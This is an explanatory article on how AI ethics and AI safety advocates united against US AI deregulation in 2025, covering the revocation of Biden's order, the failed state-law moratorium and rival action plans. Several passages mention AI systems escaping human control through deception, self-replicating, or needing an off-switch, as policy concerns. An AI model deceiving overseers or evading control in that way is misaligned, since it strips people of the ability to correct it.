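# AI ethics and AI safety advocates against deregulation in the United States, 2025

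## The two groups and the revocation of Biden's AI order

In 2025 President Donald Trump's second administration and its allies in Congress set out to remove rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. They started with federal rules, chiefly an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023, and then targeted state laws. Two groups of advocates opposed this deregulation, though until then they had spent much of their energy opposing each other.

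AI ethics advocates focus mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of workers' rights, and on holding its makers to account. They include the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded. Timnit Gebru, her co-author on an early study of bias in facial recognition, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

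AI safety advocates are concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping people carry out biological attacks or humans losing control of it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for at least six months. The same year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its Action Fund lobbies Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president is former congressman Brad Carson, fits the label less neatly because it campaigns on deepfakes and child safety as well as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

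### The quarrel up to 2024

The main dispute was over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When the pause letter came out, Gebru and three co-authors published a reply objecting that it focused on hypothetical future systems and ignored exploitation that was already happening. The reasoning is that talent, money and political attention are limited, so devoting them to an unlikely catastrophe leaves less for the people AI is hurting now, most of whom were already badly off. Many safety advocates treated present harms as small next to the disasters they feared. Some also complained that calls for "justice" gave engineers nothing specific to build.

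The two groups also disagreed about what benefited technology companies. Some ethics advocates saw extinction talk as the companies' trick to distract from the harm their products were doing. A safety advocate argued in *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, that the companies gained from the quarrel between the two groups. The essay's best example is Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who urged people to look at current problems and leave "speculative future risks" alone. His argument is close to that of the ethics advocates, who distrust Meta. Both charges could be true, and a company that wanted no rules could use whichever tactic suited it.

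Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, made the fullest case for a truce. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and they wrote in August 2024, when dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress and industry lobbyists had, in their view, pulled ahead. They did not ask either side to change its mind about which risks matter. They looked for policies that each side would want for its own reasons, and found several:

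- more money and technical staff for the agencies that would have to regulate AI;
- a proper science of measuring what AI systems can do and what dangers they pose;
- independent auditors, perhaps under a public board like the one that oversees financial auditors;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, and duties to disclose training data and internal test results;
- clear liability for developers of unreasonably risky systems.

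The argument is persuasive for the items on the list. An auditor with access to a company is useful whether the concern is biased hiring or bioweapons. But two groups that both want auditors can still disagree about what to test first, and a small budget would revive their old quarrel. Arnold and Toner also had a joint programme of new rules in mind. In 2025 the two groups only had to object to the same thing, which was easier.

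### How deep the divide ran among researchers

Two later papers tried to measure the split. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) looked at who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve machine-learning, language-processing and ethics or safety conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if authors in the same network were labelled at random.

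Roytburg and Miller's other main finding, that contact between the camps depends on a few individuals, is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, and the best-connected 5% carried 88.1%. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same authors still carried 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have co-authors across the network. Just over half of all authors (2,328 of 4,564) had keywords from both lists in their work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities are isolated from each other.

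Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, offer a more useful vocabulary. They distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide:

- **Radical confrontation:** one side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** each side declines to deal with the substance of the other's position.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** the sides share venues and acknowledge each other politely, but pursue separate agendas.
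- **Critical bridging:** they map their disagreements openly and work together on the problems they do share.

They then had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of these papers, 95.4% fell into the "disengagement" category. The remaining 163 split into 72 of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. The disengagement category includes papers on ordinary technical problems that never mention the other field, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a refusal to engage. The scoring also involved judgement, and the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its reasons and revised some of their ratings.

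Both papers describe researchers, but an advocacy director deciding whether to sign a letter to the Senate faces a different choice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that coexistence does little for mutual understanding but can let divergent groups build broad coalitions and show regulators a united front without first resolving their differences.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden's order had already shown that one document could serve both groups. According to the Transformer essay, both supported Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023).

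Section 4.2 of the order mattered most to safety advocates. In it, Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report what large models they were training, how they protected the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The tests covered, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which only a small group of theorists had worried about a few years earlier.

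Sections 6 and 7 of Biden's order addressed ethics advocates' concerns. Biden told the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and predictive policing. The Labor Department was to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and principles for employers who use AI to monitor staff. The housing department was to issue guidance on tenant-screening software that might break fair-housing law. The health department had to plan how public benefits programs using AI would notify recipients, check for unjust denials and allow appeals to a human reviewer.

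The two halves of the order differed in force. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to impose a duty on private companies, while Sections 6 and 7 mostly told federal agencies to write reports and guidance, and only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. The strongest protection for civil rights came from M-24-10, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued under the order in 2024. It required agencies to check their own AI systems for discrimination before relying on them in decisions about people's rights.

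The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which the party said "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the development of AI (The National, 2026). Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden-era actions. Order 14110 is item (ggg) on that list, according to the US Code note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

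Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. Trump dealt with those actions in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 23 January. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". He gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI, and his advisers 180 days to deliver an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

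Trump did not replace the duties that Biden's order had placed on AI companies. His Order 14179 mentions safety only in citing the title of Biden's order, and it does not mention civil rights or discrimination. It does call for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that soon appeared elsewhere.

### The AI Safety Institute in early 2025

The revocation did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute tested new models and wrote guidelines with AI companies. In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The cuts would fall on probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's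 staff because it was so new.

Meyer (2025) collected three reactions in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. ARI's Carson called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group closer to the ethics side, said closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

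The next change affected terms used by both groups. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised partnership agreement with new instructions. Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", whereas the earlier agreement had encouraged work on finding discrimination in model outputs.

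Genevieve Smith, who directs a responsible-AI programme at Berkeley, countered for the ethics side that bias is a measurable defect. In her team's tests, ChatGPT's replies to prompts in varieties such as African American or Indian English were more demeaning and showed poorer comprehension than its replies to standard American or British English. On 21 March researchers released an open letter affirming a scientific consensus that AI can worsen bias and discrimination, and more than 200 signed it.

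At this stage the two groups acted separately. Green-Lowe, Carson and Givens each spoke for one organisation, and the researchers' letter dealt only with bias and discrimination. But their reactions shared a style of argument. Carson invoked China and Givens invoked competitiveness. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who signed the letter, warned that American systems that can't follow an Indian accent will lose customers to Indian systems that can. Advocates in both groups had separately concluded that if this administration would listen to any argument, it would be one about winning.

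The Transformer essay names Venkatasubramanian among the critics who accused safety advocates of pushing speculative risks. He had also helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles that ethics advocates prized. Yet when Hendrix asked him in April 2025 which Biden-era ideas he hoped would survive, he chose testing before and after release, praised the breadth of concerns behind the first AI safety institutes, and cited a California bill that safety advocates had championed. This is only one person in one interview, but his answer is very similar to Arnold and Toner's list.

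The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025. In 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its partner consortium, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium's new task groups include one on chemical and biological security, a core safety concern. Another has "bias" in its title, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe the group's work as covering misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and resistance to attack, and do not list discrimination.

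### Preemption and the turn to the states

After Biden's order was revoked, and with no general AI law from Congress, the states became the main regulators of AI. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that work on discrimination was disappearing from federal policy but thriving in some states, including Republican ones.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a given matter. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or intrudes on a field that Congress has taken over entirely. Federal standards can set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Congress can also prohibit state rules without setting a federal standard. A president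 ordinarily can't preempt state law alone, since an executive order directs federal agencies. Revoking Order 14110 therefore left every state AI law unchanged.

Two measures from 2024 show what was at stake for each group. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Governor Jared Polis signed that May, covers AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses must also assess a system's effects, tell people when they are using it, and let anyone they turn down appeal, with human review where feasible. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later delayed it.

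California's SB 1047, the bill that Venkatasubramanian cited, would have regulated frontier AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan against mass casualties and comparable disasters, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Colorado had adopted roughly that test, so Newsom rejected the safety advocates' bill partly on an ethics advocate's criterion.

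Even so, the veto left legislators in California and elsewhere free to try again. Federal preemption would take away that freedom, and it could cover both kinds of law. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The proposal threatened both Colorado's statute and any successor to SB 1047.

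## The ten-year ban on state AI laws and the 99–1 vote

### What the House passed

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Supporters also argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China.

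That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into the budget bill as section 43201(c). The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the purposes listed just before the moratorium, which concern replacing the Commerce Department's old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) went much further, barring state and local governments for ten years after the bill became law from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

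The ban was broad largely because it covered automated decision systems, which include software that scores job applicants or tenants. This is why it applied to Colorado's discrimination law. States could still pass AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* said they were unlikely to adopt laws they couldn't enforce. Congress offered no federal rules in exchange for the ban.

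Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The first change had little effect, since almost all commercial software crosses state lines. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said in early June that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

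### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps out of such a bill any provision that doesn't affect the budget, or that affects it only as a by-product of some other policy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that a plain ban on enforcing state laws was therefore unlikely to survive in the Senate.

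Cruz's solution, in the text he released on 5 June, was to require states to observe the moratorium if they wanted funds from BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme of about $42 billion. Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, ruled that this complied with the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called her decision a surprise.

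Under a revised text of 25 June, states that regulated AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the new language still put the full $42 billion at risk. In a memo of 26 June, later published as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, listed the effect on existing BEAD funding as an unresolved problem under the Byrd Rule.

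Linking the ban to broadband solved Cruz's procedural problem, but Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judged that the move backfired because opponents could now warn states about their broadband grants. Library and internet-access groups with no particular stake in AI regulation joined the opposition.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic in the Senate. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on recording artists, especially Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their name, image, voice and likeness.

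At 9:55 that night Arnold and Bullock published *The AI Moratorium* (2025), an analysis concluding that the new text's exemptions would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

Cruz's earlier text had exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that don't single out AI. The compromise listed Blackburn's laws as examples, but it exempted a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI tools and what they produce, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. Its burden on AI is therefore disproportionate in the ordinary sense of the word, so the act would have failed the test for exemption despite being on the list.

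The burden test might instead have applied only to the last item in the list, the common law (law that judges develop case by case). Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely, because a comma separated the test from the list, which suggests that it governed every item, and because a body of law as general as the common law would hardly burden AI disproportionately. By contrast, the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the compromise as simply adding a few specific examples to an existing exemption. The clause also referred to what a law needed to achieve its underlying purposes, so a sympathetic judge might have found that the ELVIS Act burdened AI no more than necessary.

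But Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court. Arnold and Bullock expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it, and a few such cases could have used up much of the five years. They also warned that the new test might remove the old text's exemption for facial recognition and data protection laws. In that respect, the compromise was worse for ethics advocates than the version it replaced.

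### The letters and who signed them

The organised campaign began before the House vote. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), signed by 141 organisations, went to House leaders on 19 May. Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group, and most of the other signers were unions, civil rights organisations, consumer groups and artists' associations. The signers objected that, under the ban, even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public.

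Two days later, 77 groups sent a letter that focused on children. The coalition's leaders included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and Encode AI, a safety group founded by students. According to Common Sense Media (2025), the coalition warned that the ban would stop states from acting on sexualised AI companions and social media algorithms, or protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection was closest to safety advocates' usual concerns, since employees may be the first to learn that a new model is dangerous.

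ARI also started a joint petition with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, two groups critical of large technology companies. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that it gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks. He also cites a Common Sense survey in which 81% of voters agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The question's wording included an argument against the moratorium, so the figure probably overstates how many voters had a settled view.

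When the Senate's version appeared, Demand Progress organised a second letter, dated 25 June and addressed to senators. The letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), reused the title and most of the text of the May letter, but the signers now called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and ruled out any compromise, writing that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

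The concerns of both ethics and safety advocates appear in the letter. The signers wrote that Congress had left Americans vulnerable to "existing threats described above such as discrimination" and to the industry's "unpredictable safety risks". They then described abuses ranging from unfair rents and "serious violations of ordinary Americans' civil rights" to cyberattacks and "the production of biological weapons". The letter has several paragraphs on discrimination, health care decisions, deepfakes and harm to children, but only part of one sentence on biological weapons. This emphasis reflects who organised the letter, but ARI and DAIR could still both sign it.

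The signers also acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the budget bill. They wrote that "there are some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other", but that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They mentioned no disagreement over which AI risks matter most and simply listed everyone's concerns.

On 30 June, the day after the compromise, Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and ARI led more than 130 organisations in sending senators another letter. Their argument was close to LawAI's. They said many recent state laws would fall outside the exemptions because those laws burden AI "by design". The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes this argument at length. The signers ranged from the NAACP to conservative Christian and anti-trafficking groups.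 The Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology.

| Group | Demand Progress letter, 25 June | Letter on the compromise, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | No | No |
| Algorithmic Justice League | No | No |
| DAIR | Yes | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | Yes | No |
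| ARI | Yes | Yes |
| Encode AI | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No | No |

The five groups marked "yes" for 25 June had also signed the 19 May letter. A missing signature doesn't mean a group supported the moratorium. EPIC (2025), for example, issued its own statement against the compromise on 30 June. EPIC made the same point about the ELVIS Act, and its executive director, Alan Butler, added that the ban would let companies keep building "unproven, discriminatory AI systems".

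The signers of the 25 June letter named both discrimination and biological weapons, the main concerns of AI ethics and AI safety advocates respectively. The signers of the 30 June letter mentioned neither and wrote about children, artists and consumers, because by then the aim was to win over Blackburn and other Republicans.

### Why 99–1 was a close vote

Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the evening of 30 June, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". About an hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to strike the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night session of amendment votes. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives the result as 99–1, record vote number 363. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina,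 a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

The contest had been much closer than the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, and on Monday morning they seemed to have enough votes to keep the moratorium. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, counts Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and, once she changed sides, Blackburn as the Republicans against it. With the Democrats, that made 50 votes, and a tied amendment fails. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them, and the moratorium was probably lost, though by two votes rather than 98.

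Once Cruz could no longer win, other Republicans gained nothing by defending a provision that governors of their own party opposed. Their leaders also needed the party united to pass the budget bill, which passed the Senate later that day only because Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media and wanted the provision to fail, agreed that it had looked likely to survive just hours earlier.

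President Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium. Inside Privacy reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that first approved the moratorium, promised to keep trying to preempt state AI laws.

### Who won it

Several groups claimed credit for the result or received it from others. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie writes that ARI helped organise the coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators, helped collect the petitions, and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers a few days before the vote. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits LawAI's overnight analysis, which advocacy groups took to Senate leaders on Monday. By that evening, Blackburn had withdrawn. The essay argues that she might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI, LawAI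 and others.

Nguyen's account centres on two conservatives close to Trump's movement. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". The two spent the day urging listeners to contact their senators, and Davis says 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise her his audience's support. He announced her change of position two hours before she confirmed it.

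Davis also lobbied the White House to keep Trump from endorsing the compromise in public. According to Cruz, Trump had privately called it "a terrific agreement". Supporters of the moratorium were waiting for him to say so openly, which would have made it easier for Republican senators to vote with Cruz, but he never did.

Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis's account was basically accurate. His confirmation is some evidence for it, since his organisation could have claimed more of the credit, though a safety group looking for Republican allies has reasons to be generous to them. Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

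The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives more weight to the preceding weeks, when Republican governors, state lawmakers and conservative organisations had been weakening support for the ban. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They supported the budget bill but not a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens", as quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Forty state attorneys general also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and so did the conservative Heritage Foundation.

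These accounts mostly explain different parts of the result. The governors and attorneys general had made opposition respectable for Republicans, but they had objected before Sunday and Blackburn made the deal anyway. Something on Monday changed her mind. LawAI's analysis gave her a reason that concerned her own state's law, and on Tuesday she cited "problems with the language". Bannon and Davis gave her political protection if she broke with Cruz. Trump's silence, which Davis had lobbied for, best explains why the remaining Republicans gave up so quickly. The advocacy groups supplied the legal argument and much of the organisation, but they probably couldn't have won those last votes on their own.

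### A defeat for technology companies more than a win for AI safety

The Transformer essay expresses doubt that the vote showed much support for AI safety. Blackburn was willing to accept the moratorium while she believed it spared laws on children and artists, and turned against it only when she learned that it might not. Many of the groups on her side had similar priorities. The essay calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" and argues that a moratorium only on extreme-risk laws such as SB 1047 would probably have passed.

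ARI's explanation partly supports this. Its president, Brad Carson, said the moratorium failed because it threatened "so many laws important to voters", and gave children's safety, artists, consumer protection and transparency as examples. A narrower ban would have left most of those laws alone. It would probably also have kept Blackburn's vote, which by Nguyen's count was one of the few that mattered.

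The bet isn't safe, however. The governors' objection was about states' powers and would have applied to a narrow ban too. Some populists also feared advanced AI itself. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Hawley and Paul would probably still have opposed a narrower ban, so its supporters could have lost only one more Republican and still passed it.

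Much the same argument applies to ethics advocates. When Cruz withdrew the compromise, he blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI", and complaints about algorithmic discrimination were unlikely to win over many of his Republican colleagues. His compromise named child safety and artists' rights among its exemptions, but included no similar exemption for state laws written to stop discrimination by algorithms or to prevent a catastrophe.

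## The AI Action Plan and the rival People's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Order 14179 had called for. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, wrote it. Most of its proposals aimed to speed up AI development, for example through faster permits for data centres, more electricity and wider use of AI in government, but the plan also covered state AI laws, bias and the dangers of frontier AI. A day earlier, more than 90 organisations had launched a competing statement, the People's AI Action Plan.

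### State laws and federal money

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), held in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that "AI-related Federal funding" should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that the federal government should leave alone "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Under the plan, the White House budget office would work with agencies that run AI funding programmes, and those agencies would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit its funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own duties.

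The plan's funding restriction was much weaker than the moratorium. Cruz had tied his version of the moratorium to BEAD broadband grants, whereas the plan named no fund and didn't define "burdensome". In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding for states, which left agencies little to withhold. He also doubted that the FCC, which regulates telecommunications, could lawfully preempt many state AI laws. Bullock had already been critical of preemption, having helped write the LawAI analysis that damaged the Cruz–Blackburn compromise.

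Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports was more worried. In a statement collected in Iyer's *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), she complained that states couldn't tell which laws would count as burdensome or which funds were at risk. That uncertainty might discourage a cautious legislature from regulating AI even if no agency withheld funds.

The AI Action Plan also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations and its past orders, so that the government could drop or change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission enforces general laws that protect consumers from unfair and deceptive practices. Ethics advocates rely on such laws where no AI law exists, so the review could matter more to them than the funding condition.

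### Bias, misinformation and "woke AI"

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NIST had already made similar changes to its research partnership agreement in March.

Trump signed a companion order the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed agencies to buy only large language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

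One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which ethics advocates could agree was a defect. But Trump's definition of DEI in AI also covers "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The first two are standard ideas in research on discrimination, and the third could describe an attempt to correct it. If a developer adjusts a model that draws nearly every doctor as a white man, the change may count as bias under Trump's definition even though it fixes one by Genevieve Smith's standard.

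The order is narrower than its title suggests. It applies to government purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets a company meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), specifications or test results. Companies that break the terms may still have to pay for withdrawing the model. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in Iyer's collection that the government can choose what it buys but can't use that power to punish developers for ideas they offer to other customers.

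### Frontier AI, interpretability and biosecurity

Safety advocates found more to like in the AI Action Plan, which called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers on testing frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a military-led research programme on interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its output), control and resistance to attack. It also called for agencies to prepare for AI incidents and recruit leading AI researchers.

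The AI Action Plan's strictest measure concerned biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that check the requested sequences and verify their customers. The plan called for the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It proposed nothing as strict for AI companies and did not restore the reporting duty in Biden's order.

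The AI Action Plan also fell far short of what the Future of Life Institute had requested in March. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) called for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI. He tried to appeal to Trump by arguing that these measures would protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. The White House adopted research into AI control, but not the moratorium or the off-switch requirement.

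Several of the plan's measures resemble the common ground that Arnold and Toner identified in 2024: a better science of AI evaluation, more technical staff in government and preparation for incidents. The plan left out independent auditors, disclosure duties and clear liability, the items on that list that would have bound companies most directly. It named weapons and cyberattacks as specific testing priorities, but not discrimination. It also called for guidance to help agencies evaluate AI systems "for compliance with existing law". That could include civil rights law, but an administration removing DEI from its risk framework was unlikely to begin with those statutes.

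### The People's AI Action Plan

The AI Now Institute helped organise the People's AI Action Plan and published its launch statement on 22 July. The coalition expected technology companies to get most of what they wanted from the White House. Its own priorities were good jobs, working public institutions, online safety for children, affordable clean energy and relief from technology monopolies. It also wanted teachers, workers, health care providers, parents and the communities most affected by AI to decide how and where AI is used, including whether some AI technologies should be "never used at all".

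The People's AI Action Plan was closer to a statement of principles than a policy programme, and the coalition left detailed proposals to its members. Color of Change, a racial justice group, wanted Congress to require bias audits, community consent for technology infrastructure and penalties for discriminatory AI, according to its statement in Iyer's collection. The loose format let unions, climate groups and civil rights lawyers sign together without agreeing on a bill, but it also meant that the plan offered no single alternative to the White House's proposals on issues such as DNA screening.

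The launch list includes AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC, but not ARI, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The list is incomplete. It has 88 names, although AI Now counted more than 90 organisations, and it omits New America's Open Technology Institute, which announced its signature in *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025). Sarah Myers West of AI Now later put the number at over 100, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, last updated in March 2026, puts it at more than 130. A safety group could therefore have joined after the launch.

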